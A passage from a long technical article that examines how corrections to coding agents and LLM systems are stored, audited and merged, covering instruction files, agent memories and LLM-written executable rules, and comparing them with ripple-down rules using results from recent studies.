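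Retraining without an edit tests its effect directly, but training varies by chance, so one comparison is weak evidence. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 single examples by training a full model and 50 reduced ones from each of 50 random starting points, a total of 2,550 runs. Misra and colleagues' models took a few hours each to train. At three hours a run, retraining just once without each of the 20,000 summary edits would take nearly seven years on the same equipment.

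Checking one disputed edit is feasible, but removing it may have no effect if hundreds of other edits train the model to do the same thing. It is often more useful to remove a whole group, such as every edit by one person, and compare several models trained with and without that group.

Removing an edit's influence is harder when training happens in rounds. Later drafts in the log come from a model that had already learned from the disputed edit, and people's edited texts keep some of the draft's style, so deleting the disputed edit leaves traces of it in later ones. Model editing has a similar problem, because each change is calculated from weights that earlier edits have altered. *PersonaEdit* leaves how to undo an edit to future work. The reliable way to undo one is to restore a copy of the model saved before the edit and repeat all the later edits.

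## Instruction files that grow by correction

An instruction file holds the standing instructions that a coding agent (an LLM agent that writes and runs software) reads before it starts work. Suppose an agent installs a project's packages with npm, but the project uses a different package manager, pnpm. The developer adds "Use pnpm, not npm" to the file, and every later session starts with that line in the prompt. Part of the appeal is that the developer can undo this correction in seconds by deleting the line, whereas undoing one edit to a model's weights may mean restoring an old copy and repeating every later edit.

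The companies that make these agents recommend the practice. In *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic advises developers to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when they type a correction they also typed last session. In *Customization*, OpenAI gives similar advice for its agent Codex and suggests having the agent write the line. Nobody has to state a condition for the new line or check it against earlier work.

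### Where the products keep corrections

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files named CLAUDE.md. A company can have one for all its staff, a developer can have one for their own projects, and a project can have one that the whole team shares. Claude Code joins them into a single text, with the most specific file last. OpenAI's Codex does much the same with files named AGENTS.md, according to *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. By default, it stops adding files when the combined text reaches 32 KiB, or very roughly 5,000 words. Because Codex starts with the most general file, a team that exceeds the limit would first lose its most specific instructions, which are meant to take precedence.

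Both agents can also keep notes of their own. Claude Code does this by default, saving what it selects from the user's corrections and preferences. At the start of each session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the main notes file, whichever is shorter, and it opens the other notes only when it needs them. Codex's version, which OpenAI describes in *Memories*, is off by default and builds its notes in the background from earlier sessions.

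GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores more structured entries. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a version number that must match in three places. The entry states this fact, cites the three lines of code and gives a reason. Before using a fact, Copilot checks the cited lines in the current code. If they contradict the fact, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected one. When GitHub planted false entries, Copilot consistently caught them.

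This is a useful check, but the citations are evidence that a fact is true, not a record of where it came from. In GitHub's example, Copilot inferred the rule from a change that updated all three places together, not from a developer's correction. According to GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, citations for personal preferences may include the user's own words, which would lead an inspector much closer to the original correction.

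| Store | Who writes it | Evidence of where an entry came from | When an entry disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Developers, or the agent on request | The project's version history | When somebody deletes it |
| Claude Code's own notes | Claude | Whatever Claude includes in the note | When Claude or the user deletes it |
| Codex's own notes | Codex | Supporting evidence from earlier sessions | When Codex or the user removes it |
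| Copilot Memory | Copilot | Cited code, or sometimes the user's words | After 28 days without use, or when somebody deletes it |

People can read all four, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits to control Codex's notes, because the software generates them. Copilot's 28-day limit removes stale advice, but an auditor who asks in June about a change made in April may no longer find the entry that led to it.

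Administrators can also switch Copilot Memory off for a project, an option GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Copilot then stops reading the project's stored facts but doesn't delete them. Anyone who inspected those facts without checking whether Memory was on would wrongly expect Copilot to use them.

### How the files grow

Software teams usually keep instruction files in a version control system such as Git, which saves each change as a "commit" with its author, date and a short message. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used these histories to study 2,303 files from 1,925 open-source projects. The median file had 485 words for Claude Code, 336 for Codex and 535 for Copilot, so most take only a few minutes to read.

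The files scored as fairly difficult to difficult on a standard readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. But the scores correlated at only 0.19 with the judgement of a person who read 100 of the files. Short lists of commands scored as easy and dense descriptions of a project's design as hard, whether or not a developer on the project would have struggled with them.

The files change often. Depending on the agent, 59% to 67% of them had changed in more than one commit, typically one to three days apart. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. A 485-word file that gained 57 words and lost 15 each time would double in about a dozen changes. In a sample of 100 commits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and at most 19 deleted any.

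The study doesn't show how many of the new lines followed an agent's mistake. The researchers think developers were mostly responding to new requirements as their projects evolved, because someone fixing a faulty prompt would probably make several changes within the hour.

### Whether the files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with and without instruction files, then ran tests on the resulting code. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code, a similar agent. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Of the tasks, 138 came from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming tasks from projects without such files.

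The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. Agent-generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and raised costs by 20% to 23%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files was 0.21, which by a rough calculation is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six.

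In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller comparison of Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.5). Each agent tried every task three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs in total.

| Condition | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% passed | 58.8% passed |
| Whole AGENTS.md file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
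| Reference pages the agent could open | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within what chance could produce, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri's simulations show that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also uninformative because the agent always passed or always failed. Khatri examined several near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill, not information that an instruction file could have supplied.

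Instruction files can still change how an agent works. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task on average, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but Gloaguen and colleagues also saw instruction files change agents' behavior in a larger study. Their agents ran more tests and used project-specific tools more when given the files.

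Passing tests is therefore a poor measure of whether a correction worked. A developer who adds "Use pnpm, not npm" wants the agent to use pnpm, even though this may make no difference to the finished code. GitHub's trial of Copilot Memory measured how often developers accepted the agent's proposed changes into the project. This is closer to what developers want, since they may care about conventions that no test covers. They accepted 90% of changes with memory and 83% without. The difference was highly significant, although GitHub was testing its own product.

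In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) directly measured whether Claude Code followed an instruction across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. One line in the instruction file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`. The other lines were realistic padding. The table shows how many functions had the comment in the main Sonnet 4.6 tests.

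| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| No instruction file | 0% |
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line at the top, a quarter down, halfway, three quarters down or at the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One, two or four instruction files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradictory instruction in another file | 63.7%, 64.1% |

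The instruction clearly works, because the agent never wrote the comment without it. But even with such a simple instruction, the agent left the comment out of about a third of functions. The length of the file, the position of the instruction and the number of files made no detectable difference. With 50 sessions per condition, the study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point effect of any of these, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length.

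McMillan's result for file length seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. However, McMillan tracked only one line. With a longer file, the agent might follow that line just as often but miss more of the others.

None of these experiments tested whether adding a line about an agent's mistake to its instruction file keeps the agent from repeating it, which is what a developer who has just corrected an agent most needs to know.

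### Contradictory and missed instructions

In a ripple-down tree, an exception overrides the rule above it because the program always tests them in that order. Instruction files have no such mechanism. If a team adds "Use npm in the `legacy` folder" below "Use pnpm, not npm", both lines are in the prompt, and the second overrides the first only if the model interprets them that way. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose "arbitrarily" between contradictory rules. OpenAI says later files override earlier ones in Codex, but Codex joins the files into one text, so this also depends on the model.

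Codex does offer one override that the software enforces. If a folder contains a file named AGENTS.override.md, Codex ignores the AGENTS.md file in the same folder. This settles which instruction applies, but it also drops any other instructions in AGENTS.md that the team still wanted.

Claude Code lets developers attach a condition to a file of rules so that they load only when Claude reads certain files, such as those in the `legacy` folder. This is the closest equivalent to a ripple-down condition, because the software tests it the same way every time. But it can test only a file's name and location, so a team couldn't use it for a rule about code that handles payments unless file names or folders identified all that code.

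McMillan's contradictory instruction told the agent never to put comments inside a function. It had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the `// @tracked` line, so the agent broke the contradictory instruction in about 64% of functions. An inspector who read both instructions could not have told which one the agent would follow more often. This was only one pair of instructions, and another pair might turn out differently.

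Models follow instructions less reliably when there are many of them, even if none conflict. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from instructions for agents, used prompts that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Models rarely followed the longest prompts perfectly. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 words to include in a text. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of words, then declined more sharply.

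*Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes measuring this limit as the number of rules a model can follow at a given success rate. Each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so that no rule depends on any other. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of its replacements correct. Newer models presumably manage more.

A success rate of 95% still leaves plenty of room for error. If p is the chance that a model follows each of n rules and its mistakes are independent, then

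chance of following every rule = pⁿ

If an agent has an independent 95% chance of following each of 38 rules, its chance of following all of them is 0.95³⁸, or about 14%. Few tasks involve every line of an instruction file, so the real figure would usually be higher. But each added line that does apply is one more the agent can miss, and the developer may see only that an older correction has stopped working.

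### Loss when a model rewrites the file

An LLM can shorten a file that has grown too long, but it may remove corrections that people still need. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrote all its notes at each step while working through tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

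Their own method, ACE, adds small entries instead of rewriting the whole text. An LLM attempts a task, draws lessons from the result and drafts new entries, which ordinary code then adds to the list. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the LLM has marked it helpful or harmful. ACE beat strong rival methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

The identifiers make an entry easy to follow over time, and the counts resemble the "credentials" that Compton and colleagues kept for ripple-down rules. But credentials count the cases that satisfied a rule, while ACE's counts rely on an LLM's assessment of which entries helped. ACE also removes entries that its similarity search flags as duplicates, so it could delete one of two entries that differ only in when they apply.

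Rewriting can also do gradual damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes while it worked on a long series of visual puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
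| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then lost some or all of the gain. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with theirs.

A further test suggests that repeated rewriting, rather than bad lessons, caused the problem. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without notes, and it still solved them all after summarising the correct solutions in one go. But when it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, even though it had the correct solutions throughout.

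One cause was that the rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the lesson interfered with other tasks. In an instruction file, "Use npm in the `legacy` folder" might similarly become "Use npm". A ripple-down exception consists largely of its condition, so such rewriting discards the part of a correction that protects other cases. But the notes came from solved puzzles rather than human corrections, so an instruction file might deteriorate faster or more slowly.

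Even a rewrite that preserves a lesson can erase the record of where the lesson came from. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent memory in which useful lessons persist while the details of events fade. In a simulated household, a note about using a desk lamp accumulated confirmations from different kinds of object, but later versions no longer listed them. The note became shorter and more general, as the memory's designers intended, but a reader could no longer check it against the cases that supported it.

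### Tracing a line and its effects

If people edit the file themselves and keep it in Git, it is easy to check what it contains and where each line came from. Git can show the file as it stood on any date and which commit last changed each line. Each commit's identifier also depends on the one before it, so anyone with an earlier copy can tell if the history has been altered.

The reason for a change is easier to lose. In one commit that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues print, a developer changed the command `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`, probably because pnpm has its own `setup` command, which the shorter version would run instead of the project's. A later editor who didn't know this might remove "run" as unnecessary. Claude Code strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives the text, so developers can write the reason beside the line in one of these comments without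 affecting the agent's behaviour.

The project's history doesn't record everything the agent reads. A developer's personal instructions and Claude's own notes normally stay on that developer's computer, so the agent can behave differently for two colleagues with identical copies of the project. Claude Code and Codex can both log which instruction files they loaded, and an auditor would need those logs from each person's machine.

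Even then, the logs don't show which line affected the output. The agent's own remarks are little help. In McMillan's main tests, the agent mentioned the instruction to add a `// @tracked` comment to functions in fewer than 10% of sessions. It included the comment in 72% of functions in those sessions and 63% in the others.

To find out what else a new line changed, a developer has to run repeated trials with and without it. McMillan used 50 sessions per condition to study a single instruction, and few teams would do that for every correction. A developer who adds a line, tries it twice and sees the right result has learned very little about how reliable it is, and almost nothing about its effect on other tasks.

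Even after reading the whole file, it is also hard to predict whether the agent will follow a particular line. In McMillan's tests, the share of functions with the comment ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the task. Within a session, the odds of including it fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function, though the pattern varied between tasks and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

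## Executable rules that language models write from corrections

An LLM can program a hook. An expert describes a mistake in ordinary words, the LLM turns the description into a condition and a fix, and a program then tests the condition on every new case. The expert has to judge a condition that the LLM wrote, rather than choose one as a pathologist using ripple-down rules does.

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a detailed version of this approach. Agent Gym is a Google Cloud framework that corrects an existing LLM agent's output without changing the agent. The demonstration agent processes invoices and decides whether to reject them.

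### One correction in Agent Gym

Suppose the agent rejects Marta's invoice for the cardboard boxes because no work authorisation form came with it. An accountant opens the case and types that deliveries of goods don't need the form. The correction then goes through these steps:

1. An LLM reads the comment together with the case, the existing rules and a written guide to the company's policies. It proposes conditions, such as that the decision is "reject" and the reason contains "work authorisation".
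2. Code checks that the rule has a valid format and that its conditions are true of Marta's invoice. If they aren't, the LLM broadens them.
3. Code tests the conditions on a sample of other cases. Suppose they also match a plumber's invoice, which the agent was right to reject. The LLM adds a condition that excludes it, such as the supplier's name, and the checks start again.
4. After at most three rounds, the accountant sees the rule, with a warning if it still matches other cases. They can approve it or ask for changes, which go through the same checks.

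Ordinary code runs this loop, so the LLM can't skip a check. The conditions use 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" and numeric comparisons, and a rule applies only if all its conditions are true. Whether a rule applies depends only on the agent's output.

The fix can be less predictable. Some rules set a field to a fixed value, while others call an LLM to work out new values for particular fields. If the agent stopped too early, as it did with Marta's invoice, an LLM carries out the remaining steps and writes a new result. The accountant can be sure that the rule will catch the next such rejection, but can't be sure what the LLM will then decide.

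With each rule, the software stores who approved it, when, for which cases, and which section of the policy guide it relates to. It logs the session that produced the rule and backs up the whole rule base before any change. For each invoice, it keeps the agent's original output and the corrected one, along with the rules it evaluated, the rules that matched, the changes it planned, and the model, token count and response time of any LLM call. An inspector who doubts a rule can trace it to the invoice, the accountant and the conversation behind it, whereas GARVAN-ES1 offered only "possibly wrong see ken".

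There is no evidence yet that the rules improve an agent. Omran and colleagues provide a working open-source implementation and test its parts, but they do not measure how many errors the rules fix or cause. Their claim that the loop "guarantees rule correctness" is too strong. The loop can confirm that a rule is well formed, matches the target case and avoids the sampled cases, but a rule that passes these checks could still be wrong.

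### Differences from ripple-down rules

Adding Marta's name to the rule satisfies the check, but the accountant's reason was that she delivers goods, so the next supplier of goods will get the same wrong rejection. Omran and colleagues list the supplier's name, the amount and the type of service among the conditions the LLM may add. A pathologist can also choose a poor condition, but at least knows why the two patients differ, whereas the LLM accepts any condition that removes the unwanted matches.

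The check counts every other matching case as collateral, but the rule may be right to match some of them. If the sample includes a stationer's invoice that the agent wrongly rejected for the same reason, the LLM will narrow the rule to exclude that invoice, even though the rule should cover it. The accountant can ask for a wider rule if they notice this.

Ripple-down rules check a new rule against stored cornerstone cases, whereas Agent Gym uses a sample. If a rule would wrongly match a share f of all cases, then

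chance that a random sample of n cases reveals no error = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a rule wrongly matches 1% of invoices, a sample of 50 would miss the problem about 61% of the time. The sample always includes the new case but may not include the cases behind earlier rules, so a new rule could undo an old correction without warning. The software already records which cases each rule was written for. Testing every new rule against all of them would take little work and come much closer to the cornerstone check, although it would still check only which rules apply, not what an LLM writes afterwards.

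Agent Gym's rules also form a flat list instead of a tree of exceptions. This makes a single rule easier to read, because it contains all its conditions. But when several rules concern the same part of the output, the software applies only one, so a new rule with a higher priority can presumably displace an older one whose text hasn't changed. The software checks for clashing priorities and overlapping rules before it saves anything, which should catch many such problems. Ripple-down rules don't need this check, because an exception's place in the tree already limits the cases it can affect.

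A correction rule that matches a case may still not run. Before the correction stage, a separate component that relies partly on an LLM scores how well the agent's decision complies with the policy guide. If the score is below 60%, the process stops before any correction rule runs, which an inspector wouldn't learn from reading only the rules.

### Testing rules on held-out examples

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) measured how well rules written by an LLM work. The rules are mostly regular expressions, which are text patterns such as one or two digits followed by the name of a month. In the main experiment, the rules had to find personal information to be removed from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

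RuleChef sets aside a fifth of its examples and doesn't show them to the LLM when it asks for revisions. It keeps a revision only if the F1 score on those examples doesn't fall or the precision rises. Precision (P) is the share of the rules' matches that are right, recall (R) is the share of the right answers that the rules find, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. "Regular formats" are dates, quantities and codes such as case numbers. "Other types" include people, organisations and places.

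| How the LLM wrote the rules | F1, regular formats | F1, other types | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With repeated revisions | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With a held-out test for each revision | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| With an LLM also directing the revisions and merging rules, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| The same, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

The held-out test helped a great deal. Without it, revisions made the rules for regular formats worse than the LLM's first attempt, because the LLM wrote patterns that fitted little beyond the failures it had seen.

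However, this test does not ensure that a correction works. RuleChef always puts users' corrections among the examples the LLM learns from, so they never count towards the held-out score. A revision could therefore pass even if the rules still got the corrected case wrong. Ripple-down rules, by contrast, guarantee the right answer for the corrected case but not average performance.

A held-out test also gives weak evidence about rules that rarely apply. The rule for quantities had 100% precision on the held-out examples, but it matched only two items there. In the final test its F1 was 5.7, because it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. RuleChef discounts small samples with the Wilson lower bound. At the usual 95% confidence level, two correct matches out of two count as about 34%, and 95 out of 100 as about 89%. But RuleChef uses the discounted figure to choose between overlapping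 rules, which can't stop a bad rule from matching where no other rule does.

The researchers found this fault by reading the rules. They wrote one sentence of feedback for each of three rules, including an instruction never to treat patterns like 1432/03 as quantities. RuleChef then repaired its rules in 92 seconds with two LLM calls.

| Type of information | Feedback given? | F1 before | F1 after |
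|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

A single sentence of feedback greatly improved the rules for quantities, though they are still poor. The score for demographic details, such as nationality and profession, fell by 2.7 points. Kovács and colleagues report that scores vary by about three points when they rerun the whole learning process, so one fall of this size doesn't show that feedback tends to damage other rules.

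But the finished rules are deterministic. If both scores come from the same texts, the repair must have changed how the rules handle demographic details. RuleChef instructs the LLM to leave unrelated behaviour alone, but its code doesn't prevent the LLM from changing other rules, and changing one rule can alter which of two overlapping matches takes precedence. Someone could find the cause by comparing the old and new rule lists, which would be far harder with two sets of model weights.

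*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test. Its system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer trials, including questions about facts the table implies but doesn't state, such as a drug's class. When an expert corrects answers about these implied facts, an LLM writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values. If there are enough values, the software holds some back and accepts the program only if it gets at least 90% of the held-back values and at least 90% of the rest right.

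The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, and the system wrote 24 programs from these corrections. On 1,201 other questions, F1 rose from 77.9 to 84.9. In a second run, which used corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs hadn't just memorised answers. This is good evidence that executable rules can carry corrections over to new cases, although no clinician took part and real corrections would be less consistent.

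The average doesn't show that F1 fell from 100 to 5.9 on 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, a group of cancer drugs, because FD-SCoPE reused a program it had learned for a neighbouring type of question. The program may have worked well for the questions it came from, but the system misjudged where the correction applied, as it might with an edit to an email.

### What an expert has to catch

After this failure, Roy Choudhury and colleagues concluded that an expert must approve each learned rule while looking at its test results. Agent Gym also requires approval. The protection this gives depends on how many bad rules reach the expert and how many the expert spots.

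Most of the rules a model writes can have valid syntax even when most are not fit to use. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had ten security experts judge rules for detecting network attacks. DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model that newer ones have long overtaken, wrote the rules from descriptions of known weaknesses rather than from corrections. When a program checked the rules and returned faulty ones to the model, the best models produced valid syntax in 85% to 87% of cases. But the experts considered only 37.5% of the rules they reviewed to be correct and fit to use. Many were not specific enough and would have raised false alarms. Newer models probably do better, but a check of the rule's format, like the one in Agent Gym, would have passed most of these rules.

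There is less evidence about the second number. A pathologist has to think about which feature matters when writing a condition, but someone approving a finished rule can just click a button. The staff who stopped changing RippleDown's comments may also have been accepting them without much thought.

Experts are less likely to approve a rule carelessly if they can see what it would do. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine LLMs with rules, describes a tool that runs a set of cases with and without a drafted rule. The tool reports which cases newly pass, which newly fail and which conclusions change, and a person then decides whether to adopt the rule. An accountant who saw that the first draft of Marta's rule would reopen the plumber's invoice could object to the rule without understanding its operators.

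Their framework also stores every LLM answer with its date, model and messages, and reuses the stored answer when the same request is repeated. If Agent Gym did this for fixes that call an LLM, an inspector could rerun an old invoice and get the original result, but this would not help them predict the result for a new one.

In *TellOnce*, when a user corrects a coding agent, an LLM turns the correction into a rule with an automatic check and invents examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it. A second LLM call, instead of an expert, labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check goes into use only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gives the expected result on every example. After three failed rounds of revision, the rule stays as plain text guidance or remains inactive.

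Across six models and 19 coding tasks, agents followed 70.1% of users' preferences when the rules had such checks, compared with 54.0% when they received the same preferences as text. Some of the checks rely on an LLM's judgement. The validation is also weaker than a comparison with real cases, because two LLM calls can misread the user's meaning in the same way.

### Refining rules from counterexamples

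*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises rules with inductive logic programming instead of an LLM. It starts with safety rules that experts wrote for an LLM agent, and with records of the agent's sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each session that the rules misclassify is a counterexample. Inductive logic programming searches for the smallest combination of conditions that separates one set of examples from another, and *AutoSpec* uses the result to edit the rules.

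In the paper's example, a rule flags every session in which the agent makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that all use a package manager to fetch software, so AutoSpec adds the exception "unless the script uses a package manager". The rule also misses a script that sends stolen credentials out by another route, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside computer.

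The first edit looks just like a ripple-down exception, but AutoSpec accepts it for a different reason. It tries many possible edits on all the labelled sessions and keeps the one with the highest F1, which it can also calculate as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe sessions the rules catch, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of unsafe sessions they miss. Suppose the rules catch eight of ten unsafe sessions and raise four false alarms, which gives an F1 of 73 out of 100. An edit that removes all four false alarms but misses one more unsafe session raises it to 82. AutoSpec would accept that edit if it found nothing better. The ripple-down check would block it if the newly missed session were a stored case.

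The tests on simulated household robots had a similar result. The experts' rule raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe sessions. The refined rules missed only three, but they raised false alarms on four safe sessions that the experts' rule had classified correctly. Most people would accept that trade, but an inspector should get a list of those four sessions, because the F1 score doesn't identify them.

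AutoSpec's main F1 scores were 98 for agents that run code and 93 for the robots. The paper describes them as results on held-out sessions, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the dataset, so they must include some that AutoSpec learned from. A separate, more trustworthy test held back 30% of the sessions and gave 95.7 for the code agents and 84.2 for the robots.

Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners to compare the refined rules with an LLM that classified sessions directly. The practitioners rated the rules 4.97 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 4.83 for being easy to improve, against 3.45 and 2.73 for the LLM. One participant doubted that anyone could change the LLM's prompt slightly without also unblocking other dangerous calls. But the practitioners saw the correct label and an explanation for each session, and the study didn't ask them to predict what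 the rules would do in a new one.

### Merging rules

If every correction adds a rule, the list soon contains near-duplicates. Omran and colleagues expect this in Agent Gym but leave merging to future work. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to merge rules for agents that call software tools.

An LLM first writes a rule for each failure separately, without seeing the rules from other failures. The order in which the failures happened therefore doesn't affect the initial rules, whereas the same cases can produce different ripple-down trees if they arrive in a different order. RIMRULE then looks for a compact set by minimising a description length:

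cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is how many of them the rules fix, and α sets how heavily to penalise length. The program tries deleting each rule, or widening it from one tool to a whole category of tools, and keeps the change if it lowers the formula's value. It stops when no single change helps, so the resulting rules may not be the best possible set.

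The part of the formula in square brackets has the same value whether the rules fix 90 failures out of 100 or only 10. The paper acknowledges that fixing nothing would also score well, and answers that the process starts from rules that already perform well. That helps only while the rules fix more than half the failures. Below that point, deleting a useful rule makes both parts of the formula smaller, which improves the score.

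The method cut the number of rules from 72 to 67 on one benchmark, and a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 31.1%. On another, it cut the number from 151 to 121, and accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.6%. When an LLM merged the rules instead, accuracy was 27.5% on the first benchmark, no better than with the original rules, and 52.1% on the second, which was worse. RIMRULE puts its rules into the agent's prompt rather than executing them, so the agent may ignore them, but a team could choose among executable rules in the same way.

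Merging rules makes it harder to trace where a rule came from and who approved it. Suppose the accountant's rule for Marta and a colleague's rule for a stationer become one rule for all suppliers of goods. Both people probably wanted this, but the merged rule also covers a furniture shop that neither considered, so neither approval extends to that shop. The record should link the merged rule to both originals and their invoices, and name whoever approved the wider version.

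If a program deletes a rule because the rule fixes too few failures to justify its length, the person whose correction produced it will see the same mistake again. Unless the software logs the deletion, the history will still show the mistake as fixed.

RuleChef instructs its LLM to give a revised rule the same name as the old one, so that the new version replaces it. This prevents duplicates, but someone who inspects the rules in January and again in June could find the same name on two different rules. Keeping the rules in Git would easily solve this.

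When RuleChef merged its rules with an LLM directing the revisions, the list shrank from 36 rules to nine after eight rounds, with little change in F1. The shorter list is easier to read in full, although merged patterns tend to be longer. But each merged rule stands for many more examples and corrections, so it is harder to tell which of them justifies a particular part of the pattern. Ripple-down rule bases are longer, but every rule keeps its own case.

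Executable rules make the effects of merging rules easy to check. A team can run the old and new lists on every archived case and review only the differences. The run takes seconds if the rules don't call an LLM. Making the same comparison for a line in an instruction file takes many repeated sessions.

### Retiring rules

Agent Gym lets people disable a rule without deleting it, so the history stays intact. Omran and colleagues also want the software to flag any rule that hasn't matched a case for some time, so that an expert can consider retiring it. That would flag rules for suppliers who have gone out of business, but also a rule about a tax form that arrives once a year. RuleChef prompts the LLM to keep rules that have had no matches, since they may help with unseen texts, and *TellOnce* removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. Both approaches are safer for rare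 cases, but neither removes rules that everyone has forgotten.

When a rule matches constantly because the agent keeps making the same mistake, Omran and colleagues propose that developers build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. This is sensible, and it keeps the list of rules short. But the accountant's comment, the invoice and the approval are attached to the retired rule. Unless the developers carry that record over, nobody can trace the new line of code or prompt sentence back to Marta's boxes.

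## Whether the guarantee survives in natural language

Agent Gym and RuleChef rely on conditions that code can test. Many corrections to an LLM's drafts depend on something vaguer, such as whether the reader is upset. Suppose a firm stores its email corrections as a ripple-down tree anyway and writes the rules as English sentences:

```
Rule 0: always -> open with a greeting and a pleasantry
  except   Rule 1: the email is a reply -> skip the greeting  (Marta)
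    except   Rule 2: the reader is upset -> greet the reader and apologise first  (Omar)
```

Omar is a customer whose boxes arrived crushed. For each new email, ordinary code walks down the tree and uses an LLM to check whether each condition holds. The LLM then writes the draft from a prompt that includes the instruction of the last rule whose condition held.

In the thyroid system, a correction that passed the check left every stored case's conclusion unchanged. That guarantee depended on four premises, all of which are weaker in natural language. Email drafts, unlike the thyroid comments, also have no single right answer to be compared with.

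### Features of free text

Ann's and Carol's records had the same fields, so the program could list every difference between them. Emails have no agreed list of features. Code can compare senders, dates and whether each email is a reply. An LLM can suggest further differences, such as tone, but it may miss the one that matters or give a different list next time.

The check is easier to pass in natural language because two emails almost always differ in some way, whereas two patients could match in every recorded feature. "The email contains the word 'crushed'" is true of Omar's email and false of Marta's, so the check would accept it, although it doesn't help with the next unhappy customer.

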